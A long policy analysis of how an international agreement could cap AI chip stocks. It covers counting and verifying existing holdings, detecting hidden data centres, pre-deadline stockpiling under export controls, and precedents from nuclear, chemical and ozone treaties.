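The claim that new chips will swamp old ones therefore holds up well without a cap but badly under a strict one. Even if owners retire 20% of all chips each year, old ones still make up about 25% of the total after three years under the freeze and 68% under the limit of 10 units. Under that limit, production wouldn't replace all the retired chips, so the total would fall to about 76 units.

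The unrestricted growth in the first row may not last, even without an agreement. Spending on AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and You sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending stayed flat and chips continued to become about 30% more cost-effective each year, old chips would make up about 24% of the stock after three years, rather than the 6% in the table. A negotiator who exempted existing chips because of 2025 growth rates would be relying on that growth to continue.

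### Why a small share can still be dangerous

Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider the objection that new chips will far outnumber existing ones. They reply that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the total. An agreement that tracked only new chips would leave the old ones available to anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model.

Suppose the world has 30 million H100-equivalents and inspectors fail to find 300,000 of them, or 1%. If the world total grows 2.6-fold each year, the hidden chips' share falls below 0.06% after three years. But at the speeds MIRI assumes for its 16-chip clusters, they could still perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount its draft bans, in under an hour.

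Whether the share or the number matters more depends on what the quota is for. If governments mainly want to stop one country from getting far ahead of another, a fixed stock matters less as everyone else's grows. If they want to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a particular kind of system, growth elsewhere doesn't make the old stock matter less. MIRI's argument is hard to answer if one shares its aim, but it supports finding and monitoring old chips rather than destroying them or deducting them from a country's quota.

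Better algorithms make the problem worse because they make old chips more useful. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, and 20% of the hidden chips break down each year. After three years, 153,600 chips would remain, but algorithms would be 27 times as efficient, so those chips could do the same amount of training as 4.1 million H100-equivalents could at the start. For the danger to stay constant, two-thirds of the remaining hidden chips would have to break down each year, a higher rate than even a two-year lifetime implies.

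Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in a single step. An owner of old chips could benefit from a discovery like that immediately. More efficient models may already be one reason rents for A100s and H100s have risen, since each chip can now do more for a customer.

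Leading developers move on from old chips fairly quickly. Epoch AI looked at how long after release developers kept using each chip design to train models that ranked among the ten largest when they appeared. For the five designs it counts as modern, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. But developers stopped using those chips because they could buy better ones. Someone with no other chips could still use them to train a model as large as the earlier ones, and newer algorithms would probably make it more capable.

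### Factories as a longer-lasting stock

The formula implies that a party's factories matter more in the long run than the chips it starts with. Suppose State C has 1,000 chips but no factories, and nobody will sell to it. State B has 100 chips, but its factories make 200 a year. If both retire 20% a year, B overtakes C in the third year, when it has 539 chips and C has 512. After ten years B has 903 and C has 107. B's factories can sustain a stock of *P*/*d*, or 1,000 chips, for as long as they keep running, however few chips B started with.

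MIRI's stricter rule for chipmaking equipment reflects this, but a quota on chips alone would leave much manufacturing capacity in place and uncounted. Suppose a country had 100 chips in service and made 62 in the past year, and a quota now limits it to 10 a year. About five-sixths of its capacity is idle. If it left the agreement and could restart everything, it would add 62 chips in a year instead of 10, though a full restart might take much longer because idle factories lose skilled workers and suppliers.

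Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if inspectors can't monitor production or stop smuggling. A ban would keep new chips from ending up at secret sites, but it would also prevent whatever useful work those chips could have done. Governments would still have to check that the factories had closed or switched to other products.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. An agreement that divided quotas between Washington and Beijing according to their installed chips would therefore overlook manufacturing capacity, an important part of the balance. Factories are easier to find than chips, and Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips.

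## Whether existing holdings can be counted

A production cap doesn't require a count of existing weapons or chips, but the other ways of treating existing stock do. If State A must remove 900 of its 1,000 units, or put all 1,000 under monitoring, State B has to believe that 1,000 is the true number.

Inspectors checking a state's first declaration have to establish that the declared items are where the state says they are and that it has no others. Establishing that there are no others is much harder, and most of the disagreement about counting chips is about this task.

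### Checking a first declaration

The process begins with a state's own report, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that this does not replace outside checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version that governments could start today. Each country reports which data centres house AI chips, counts the chips and registers their owners and locations. Foreign inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. Cameras and guarded exits can stop chips from leaving between visits.

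Random sampling works well for checking a declared stock. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and 1% are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But sampling can't detect chips held in undeclared buildings.

Inspectors can find those by comparing what owners declare with what manufacturers sold. Scher and colleagues, in an appendix on locating chips, propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a channel that left records. Domestic authorities would see all the records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples.

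Public sales data give only a partial account of existing chips. Epoch AI's count relies mostly on revenue that chip companies book when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so it can include chips without showing where they ended up. It also omits unsold chips that Nvidia and others still hold. Inspectors with access to invoices and factory records could fill in much of the missing information.

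Governments could also use satellites to find large data centres by their cooling equipment, electrical substations and waste heat. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city, and the transmission lines to carry it. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has been converted into a data centre. Governments may be fairly willing to share electricity data because it is less sensitive than most intelligence.

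Inspectors can also interview the cooling technicians, equipment vendors and researchers needed to build and run a data centre, or protect those who come forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using records from suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment, as well as news reports and social media posts. It also proposes that inspectors rule out hidden rooms by checking a facility's design, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections.

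Some of these methods work much better for a government searching its own territory than for a foreign rival. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful for finding most clusters at home but only somewhat useful for checking another country. They give whistleblowers the opposite ratings, because foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about a secret state project. Sales records and mandatory reports score well for both purposes, although a rival would have to trust the government that supplied them.

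### How small a data centre inspectors can find

All these methods work better on large sites. The MIRI draft considers clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. It is unsure about 1,000 and thinks that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The appendix sets target dates for registering each size and calculates how quickly each could perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount of training that the draft bans:

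| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | How hard to find | Target for registering it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |

The clusters that could break the rules fastest are therefore the easiest to find. They also hold most of the chips, so inspectors could register most of the world's computing power long before they had found most of the clusters. However, Article V of the draft requires each country to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, while the draft's own appendix expects the smallest ones to take two years. Most countries would presumably miss the deadline without meaning to cheat, and their rivals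 would have trouble distinguishing these delays from cheating.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements by task: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They then asked whether each task would remain feasible as the number of chips needed for a violation fell. They expect the first two to hold up fairly well and finding hidden chips to fail first. Finding hidden chips and controlling new ones have both received less attention in the proposals than keeping monitored chips within the rules.

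One estimate puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but may occupy only 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents generally use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

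Electricity records also make large data centres easier to identify than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use comparable amounts of power. Even at 10 megawatts, inspectors would have to distinguish AI data centres from factories and cryptocurrency mines, so it helps to combine electricity records with satellite images.

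The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It relies largely on one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

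Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic. They thought searching for data centres might be effective if only sites above 50,000 chips mattered, but was unlikely to be the main support of an agreement. A year later, the MIRI draft, with Aaron Scher as lead author, estimated that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips. These numbers are informed guesses that negotiators shouldn't treat as guarantees.

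Several proposals would nevertheless regulate clusters well below that size. MIRI's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ operations per second, and one by Anthony Aguirre would start at 10¹⁸. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 100 and 1,000 chips. The two plans would ban clusters outright at about 10,000 and 100,000 chips, which inspectors would have a much better chance of finding.

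### New chips and chips already sold

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, most without AI chips, but fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and a chip entered in the registry at the factory doesn't have to be found later. As distributed training improves, tracking chips also becomes more useful than tracking buildings, because several small data centres could share one training job.

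Koopmanschap and Barten say that if production tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because every new chip would already be recorded. But production tracking can't trace a chip that someone sold in 2024. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already existed when they wrote and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

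Location checks would be of limited use for counting chips already held. A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a capable state. Once secure versions existed, they would take more than another year to make up most of the world's stock, and engineers could retrofit older chips only if they knew where to find them.

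The best public evidence on chips already sold is Epoch AI's research on who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since the total matches other estimates in that unit. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres, which was never meant to be complete, covers only 15% of the world's chips.

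Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, and equal to half of China's stock if China has 2 million H100-equivalents. Some of the missing chips may well be in China, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI has never seen and should be able to reduce the number of missing chips considerably, but no government has shown that it can.

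Neither of the two papers on verification settles whether rivals would accept the result. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether laws, commercial secrecy or claims of sovereignty would keep inspectors out. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

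### Plutonium, South Africa and Syria

Some governments' first declarations of dangerous stocks have contained large gaps. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the country had produced or acquired since the 1940s, a total of about 111 tonnes. The records showed about 2.8 tonnes more than the department found when it measured its stocks. That was only 2.5% of the total, but it was enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each, and more than four times Pakistan's present stock of weapons plutonium.

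The department attributed the difference mostly to poor measurements, early estimates of reactor output and material stuck in equipment. It published the figure as an item in its accounts, and a 2012 update reduced it to 2.4 tonnes. This was a reasonable way to handle an honest error, but a rival could not have proved that the missing plutonium was stuck in equipment.

South Africa, which had a much smaller programme, built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn but did not admit until March 1993 that it had built weapons. Inspectors compared the declared amount of highly enriched uranium with what the country's pilot enrichment plant could have produced, and the two did not appear to match. South Africa then gave the inspectors the plant's operating records and let them visit former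 weapons sites. The IAEA eventually judged that the declared amounts were consistent with how the plant had run. It did not need the figures to match exactly, because it could question the people who had run the programme and South Africa had little reason left to hide anything.

The Syrian government did not cooperate in the same way. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and an international operation removed them from the country the next year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the next decade. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

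Nobody could say how large the Syrian discrepancy was in tonnes. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond those declared might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had verified the destruction of what Syria declared, which was most of the known stock, but they could not show from this that Syria had declared everything.

In some ways chips should be easier to count than any of these materials. They are separate objects, often with serial numbers, and don't get stuck in pipes. Most of the world's stock is also less than three years old, so inspectors wouldn't have to reconstruct production from the 1940s. But plutonium mostly stayed in a few government facilities, while chips have passed through distributors, cloud companies and smugglers.

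### How much a small error matters

The American plutonium account shows why a percentage can mislead. In the States A and B example, a 5% error in A's 1,000 units is 50 units, half of B's stock, while the same percentage error in B's 100 units is five. A's count would have to be accurate to within 0.5% to keep its error to five units as well.

Hidden stock matters more when an agreement requires deeper cuts. Hiding 5% of a stock makes little difference if both sides only halve what they declare. But if state A declares 950 units and hides 50, and both states accept a ceiling of 100 each, A ends up with 150 units and B with 100, a 50% lead.

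American and Chinese chip stocks raise the same difficulty. A 5% error in an American total of 14.4 million H100-equivalents would be 720,000, more than a third of China's stock on Epoch AI's figures. China would therefore need a very precise count of American chips before it could rely on a common ceiling. The problem for the United States would be that estimates of China's total range from 0.9 million to 2.8 million.

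Plan A estimates that governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. With a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that would still leave about 303,000 unfound. If the world's stock has since passed 30 million, as recent growth suggests, the number is at least 450,000. Cuofano (2026), in the newsletter *The State of AI Compute*, puts the stock at 21.3 million at the end of 2025, which would leave about 320,000.

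The danger from the missing chips depends a good deal on how concentrated they are. A single data centre with 303,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 300 megawatts, and inspectors would very probably find it. The same number spread among thousands of universities and small companies would be much harder to find, but each owner would have too few to train a large model quickly. The size of the largest cluster that inspectors could have missed therefore matters at least as much as the percentage. Koopmanschap and Barten can give only a rough upper limit of about a million chips, the number they think nobody could trace.

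### Is there an AI equivalent of naval tonnage?

Some critics think counting is hopeless. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, supports talks between the two countries but opposes any binding agreement. It argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". The number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values that training sets) is a poor measure of what the model can do, and an outsider can't tell permitted AI research from forbidden research. A country that honoured an agreement would then be vulnerable to one that cheated.

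The argument is fairly strong when applied to capability. Scher and Thiergart think tests of AI models are still too immature to verify many of the models' important properties. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, and chose to limit training operations only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Algorithms also keep improving, so an accurate count of chips in 2026 would be a less reliable guide to what their owners could build in 2029.

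But R Street's argument is about models and research, whereas a chip quota would count hardware. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most advanced AI is unusually well suited to such a count because it depends on large, expensive and visible infrastructure. The supply chain is also more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

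Naval tonnage was useful because governments could agree on how to calculate it and see whether a rival had built another battleship. It did not measure capability, since an old ton counted the same as a new one. H100-equivalents could play a similar role, but they too are an imperfect measure of capability because chips differ in their strengths, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

R Street's historical examples also support different conclusions. Japan left the Washington treaty openly, so better counting would not have kept it in. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. The Soviet case is a good reason to worry about an agreement that restricts AI research, which can take place in any office. It is a weaker objection to a limit on large data centres, which satellites can see, but it applies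 with some force to MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

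## Early movers, the counting date and states that hold less

Even inspectors who can count a stock accurately have to count it on a particular day. If the parties know that day in advance and their quotas will depend on what they hold then, each has a reason to build more beforehand.

Suppose States A and B agree to limit their combined stock to 1,100 units and to divide that total in proportion to what each holds a year from now. A has 1,000 units today and B has 100. Their quotas depend on who builds another 100 before the counting date:

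| Who builds 100 more units | A's quota | B's quota |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 100 |
| Only A | 1,008 | 92 |
| Only B | 917 | 183 |
| Both | 931 | 169 |

A gets a larger quota by building whether or not B builds, and the same goes for B. If both build, they have 1,300 units and must scrap 200 of them to get under the cap.

The waste hurts A more than B. When both build, A's quota falls from 1,000 to 931 and B's rises from 100 to 169, so B may well prefer the race to a mutual promise not to build. A could respond by using its larger factories to build more. If A built 1,000 units while B built 100, the quotas would return to 1,000 and 100, and the two states would have to scrap 1,100 units.

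If A holds *a* units, B holds *b* and the cap is *C*, A's quota is *Ca*/(*a* + *b*). One more unit for A raises its quota by about *Cb*/(*a* + *b*)². At the start, an extra unit for A adds 0.09 units to A's quota, while an extra unit for B adds 0.91 to B's. With 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, 2 million in China and a cap equal to their sum, the United States would gain 0.12 units of quota from an extra unit of its own, and China would gain 0.88.

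The common complaint that counting existing stock rewards early movers is only partly right. A proportional quota preserves the lead A built before anyone proposed a limit, but B gains more than A does from each unit added just before the counting date. Exempting existing stock gives both states a stronger reason to rush, because each can keep every unit it finishes by that date. Letting owners keep their chips under monitoring has the same effect. A common ceiling gives A almost no reason to rush, because A would have to scrap the extra units unless negotiators raised the ceiling because stocks had grown.

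Writers on environmental quotas have argued about the same formula for years. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) warns that the formula can give the largest budgets to countries that overused a resource in the past, but also says that it is simple, uses existing data and makes negotiations easier. *A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* (2020) is more critical of free permits, which it says bring windfall profits and give established firms an advantage over new ones. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which applies tradable allowances to AI, adds that allowances based on past emissions give companies less incentive to invest in efficient equipment than some alternatives do.

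### Stockpiling before American export controls

Nobody has announced a counting date for a computing quota, so there is no direct evidence of how chip buyers would react. The closest evidence comes from Chinese purchases ahead of American export controls. Those buyers wanted hardware they might soon be unable to buy, rather than a larger quota. They knew they could keep whatever arrived in time, as buyers could under a quota that exempted existing chips.

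The largest rush was for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. American controls had focused on processors, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says that Chinese firms could still acquire "massive volumes" of HBM. In August 2024 the Taipei Times reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been stockpiling it since early that year because they expected new rules. One of its sources said China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

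The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million at over $1 billion. These are outside estimates, and the first report also describes the surge as lasting the whole quarter, so some of the 7 million may have shipped outside that month.

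Patel and colleagues put China's total from all suppliers at 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Measured by 16-bit speed, that many processors would equal nearly 1.3 million H100s, or over 60% of Epoch AI's estimate of China's whole stock. Huawei still had to obtain the processors, and it got many of them by having TSMC make more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) in violation of the export rules. But Patel and colleagues considered memory the tighter constraint. They expected China's leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, so the stockpile equaled more than six years of output at that rate.

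Chinese companies also rushed to buy Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with earlier controls. According to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked in early 2025 for around a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, with delivery by the end of May if possible. One source valued the orders at more than $12 billion. Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, reported at least $16 billion in orders for the first quarter. By comparison, analysts cited by Fortune (2025) thought Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in all of 2024, for around $12 billion. Only several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders arrived before Washington began requiring a licence in April.

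Some of this demand had nothing to do with the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a popular model in January, and Tencent was adding it to WeChat, which has an enormous number of users. But one Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling H20s because the whole industry expected a ban.

The H20 rush was much smaller in computing power than the memory rush. According to Nikkei Asia, an H20 has roughly a tenth of the training performance of an H100, so even a million H20s would have added only as much training performance as about 100,000 H100s.

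Purchases of chipmaking equipment may matter for longer, since factories outlast chips. Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all, and Patel and colleagues say Chinese companies use the gap to rush-order years' worth of machines. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, but the United States did not.

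An early purchase isn't always a rush to beat controls. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out that DeepSeek acquired 10,000 A100s before export controls covered them. But a company that wanted to train large models had good reason to buy them anyway. Ordinary demand is a weaker explanation in the memory case, because so many of the purchases came in the last few weeks before the controls. The plan for those controls had also leaked about four months earlier, according to a CSIS analysis quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Negotiations over an international quota would probably give buyers much more notice than that.

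### Past dates, averages and standstills

The simplest remedy is to choose a date that has already passed. If talks begin in June 2027 and the parties agree to base their shares on what each held on 1 January 2026, nothing they build during the talks can change those shares. With a past date, the CFE Treaty would also have counted the tanks that the Soviet Union moved beyond the Urals before signing it.

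The parties would need reliable records of what they held on the counting date, and nobody has tracked AI chips centrally. They would also disagree about which date to pick. The American share of new AI computing power has risen since 2022, so the United States would want a recent date and everyone else would want an earlier one. Even after agreeing on a date, parties can dispute particular items, as they did over whether the battleship Mutsu was finished.

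A past counting date takes away the reward for building but leaves other reasons to build, since the extra units are still useful if the talks fail. *A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* suggests a harsher rule for carbon emissions, under which polluters would need permits for everything they had emitted since a past year such as 2010. A credible threat to charge for past emissions could lead companies to cut emissions before the market opened. A similar rule for State B might deduct each unit it added after the past date from its quota. If B added 100 units, its quota would fall from 100 to zero. The threat works only if B expects to sign an agreement, and a quota of zero would give it a strong reason not to.

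Negotiators could also base quotas on average holdings over several years. If they use a three-year average and B adds 100 units only in the last year, its average holding rises from 100 to 133. That raises its quota from 100 to about 129, compared with 183 when only one date counts. But if B knows about the three-year window before it opens, it can add the 100 units at the start, so they count in all three years and its quota is again 183.

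Averaging works better for what a party makes or emits each year than for what it keeps. To raise its average annual output by 100 tonnes over three years, a factory has to make an extra 300 tonnes, but a company that buys one chip before the first year and keeps it raises its average holdings by one chip with a single purchase.

The remaining option is a standstill, in which nobody builds while the talks continue. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one for five weeks in 1972, before the SALT I freeze began, and China has imposed one on its own industry. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* reports that from January 2022 China banned new or expanded plants making five refrigerant gases for their main controlled uses, except for projects that had already been through environmental assessment. The ban didn't settle how high the final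 limit would be, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says China's later cap on these gases still leaves it room to increase emissions.

A standstill on chips would mean giving up far more. At recent growth, a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents would reach 78 million a year later, so each year of talks would mean giving up about 48 million. The leading party could also be tempted to prolong the talks, since a standstill preserves its lead without diplomatic penalty. Governments would give up less if they let companies keep building but agreed at the start that chips installed after the first day of talks won't affect anyone's share. They could collect declarations at once, while sales records were fresh.

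### The Montreal Protocol's future baseline

In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, chose a future baseline for developing countries' limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases used in refrigerators and foam that damage the ozone layer less than the chemicals they replaced. *Decision XIX/6* set the baseline at each country's average production and consumption in 2009 and 2010, and froze both at those levels from 2013.

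Any government or company that read the decision knew that output in those two years would earn future rights. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*, the limit then falls to 10% below the baseline in 2015, 35% below in 2020 and 67.5% below in 2025. A country that made one extra tonne in each of the two baseline years would raise its baseline by a tonne. It would then be allowed to make just over 11 more tonnes in total through 2029, which is valuable only if there are buyers for the gas.

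Developed countries' production limits used 1989 as their base year. The parties adopted those limits in 1999, when nobody could do anything about 1989.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007), published just before the decision, had warned about this problem. It proposed a 2007 baseline and a 2008 freeze, and calculated that starting three years later would allow another 1.1 million tonnes of HCFCs. It said countries might raise their output, or just overstate it, as the baseline approached. China could already make an estimated 368,000 tonnes a year, perhaps twice what it reported making, so it had plenty of idle capacity to raise output.

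The agency's evidence was a graph of one unnamed developing country's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, an earlier group of gases. It shows a bump just before and during 1995 to 1997, the years that set that country's baseline. The graph is suggestive, but it covers a single country, chosen by an agency that was campaigning for an earlier date. If the approaching baseline caused the bump, the three-year average did not prevent it.

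It is uncertain whether HCFC output rose in response to the 2007 decision, and no published study seems to isolate the effect. The nearest evidence is about emissions. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Recent trends in global emissions of HCFCs and HFCs* summarises research which found that world HCFC emissions barely changed between 2007 and 2012, at 0.76 to 0.79 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The researchers thought the decision had helped to limit emissions well before the freeze.

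That counts against a huge worldwide surge, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. A refrigerator made in 2010 may not leak its gas until years later, and falling use in rich countries could have hidden an increase elsewhere. Even a clear rise in production would have been hard to attribute to the baseline. C2ES (2015), an American climate think tank, says China's industry grew rapidly because of cheap raw materials and energy. Some factories also earned carbon credits by destroying a by-product of one HCFC, and the Environmental Investigation Agency says the credits were worth more than the sales of the HCFC.

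The credit scheme was also protected against a rush, because only factories with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 could earn credits. This excluded about a third of the factories in developing countries. A past date protects against a rush only while people believe it won't be moved, and in 2007 the agency was worried that governments were discussing whether to let newer factories in.

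The 2007 decision was still an improvement on the rule it replaced. The US EPA's *Montreal Adjustment* shows that under the old rule developing countries could have kept increasing production until 2015 and then stayed at that level until 2040. They would hardly have agreed to a baseline of 1989, when many of them produced very little. They consented partly because the baseline date was in the future, which let them increase production for a few more years first.

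### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off of 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's counting date is 1 January 1967. Only a country that had made and exploded a nuclear device before then counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The date had passed 18 months before governments began signing the treaty in July 1968. China qualified because it had tested a bomb in October 1964. India has never qualified because it first tested one in May 1974.

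The date removed any reward for a last-minute test, but it also made the division between the five and everyone else permanent. India objected that the treaty discriminated against states without weapons, which had to give up the option of building any while the five could go on enlarging their arsenals. It refused to sign, and in 1998 one of its senior politicians, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

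*Outcome Pending Negotiations* (Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete, 2026) describes the treaty as a grand bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them but kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy under inspection. In return, the five nuclear-weapon states agreed not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The disarmament commitment has no deadline or numbers, so nobody can name a date on which the five broke it.

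Almost every country accepted these terms, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. This is strong evidence that states with less will sometimes accept an unequal cut-off date, even permanently. But most of these states did not want nuclear weapons very much, and many gained from knowing that their neighbours wouldn't have them either. Some also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Nearly every government wants more computing power, for its hospitals and companies as well as its army, so a similar cut-off for chips would require a much larger sacrifice.

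India stayed outside the treaty, built weapons and still obtained a nuclear trade agreement from the United States in 2008. Another government could reasonably conclude that a state which ignores a cut-off date for long enough will eventually get an exception. Mattelaer and colleagues want existing members to have more reason to stay in the treaty. They argue that if disarmament remains out of reach, the treaty's survival depends on greater recognition of the interests of states without nuclear weapons.

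### Why China declines nuclear limits

The 1967 date favours China, but China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Since New START expired in February 2026, the United States has called for "modernised, multilateral" talks that would include China. According to *Arms control crossroads* (The News, 2026), China responds that its nuclear doctrine is defensive and based on minimum deterrence, and that the two countries with the largest arsenals should make deeper cuts before they expect others to accept limits. The article's author advises the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons but wrote in a personal capacity.

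This position has some force, because on Kristensen and Korda's estimates a treaty that froze both stockpiles would leave Russia with seven times as many warheads as China. The adviser in The News complains that ceilings without prior cuts by the largest powers "risk freezing disparities", as Pakistan does about fissile material.

A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, as in New START, would instead let China build more. China might still refuse, because inspections would reveal where its weapons were, and a country with a small arsenal relies more on an enemy being unable to find all of its weapons.

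The argument from minimum deterrence has weakened because China is adding warheads quickly. The United States has suggested that China's arsenal may approach 1,000 warheads by 2030. Mattelaer and colleagues call the build-up a break with China's traditional approach and regard it as one of two main causes of nuclear instability, along with Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine.

Waiting also improves the terms China could expect later. If Russia stayed at 4,400 warheads, China's share of their combined total would rise from about 12% at 620 warheads to nearly 19% at 1,000. A proportional treaty signed in 2030 would then give China a considerably larger quota than one signed today. This gives China a reason to delay a treaty, though there is no evidence that it is why China is building more warheads.

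### America's lead and the objections to it

American officials and companies have said openly that they want to stay ahead in computing power. In April 2025, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that American dominance in AI was "contingent on America's continued compute advantage". It supported the diffusion rule partly because China and other countries under export controls would be "frozen at the rule's current technology threshold" while the United States and its partners moved on to better chips. It said that by 2027, countries with the older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model.

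The Trump administration dropped that rule but kept the aim. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects statements made around the time of the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance". The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States.

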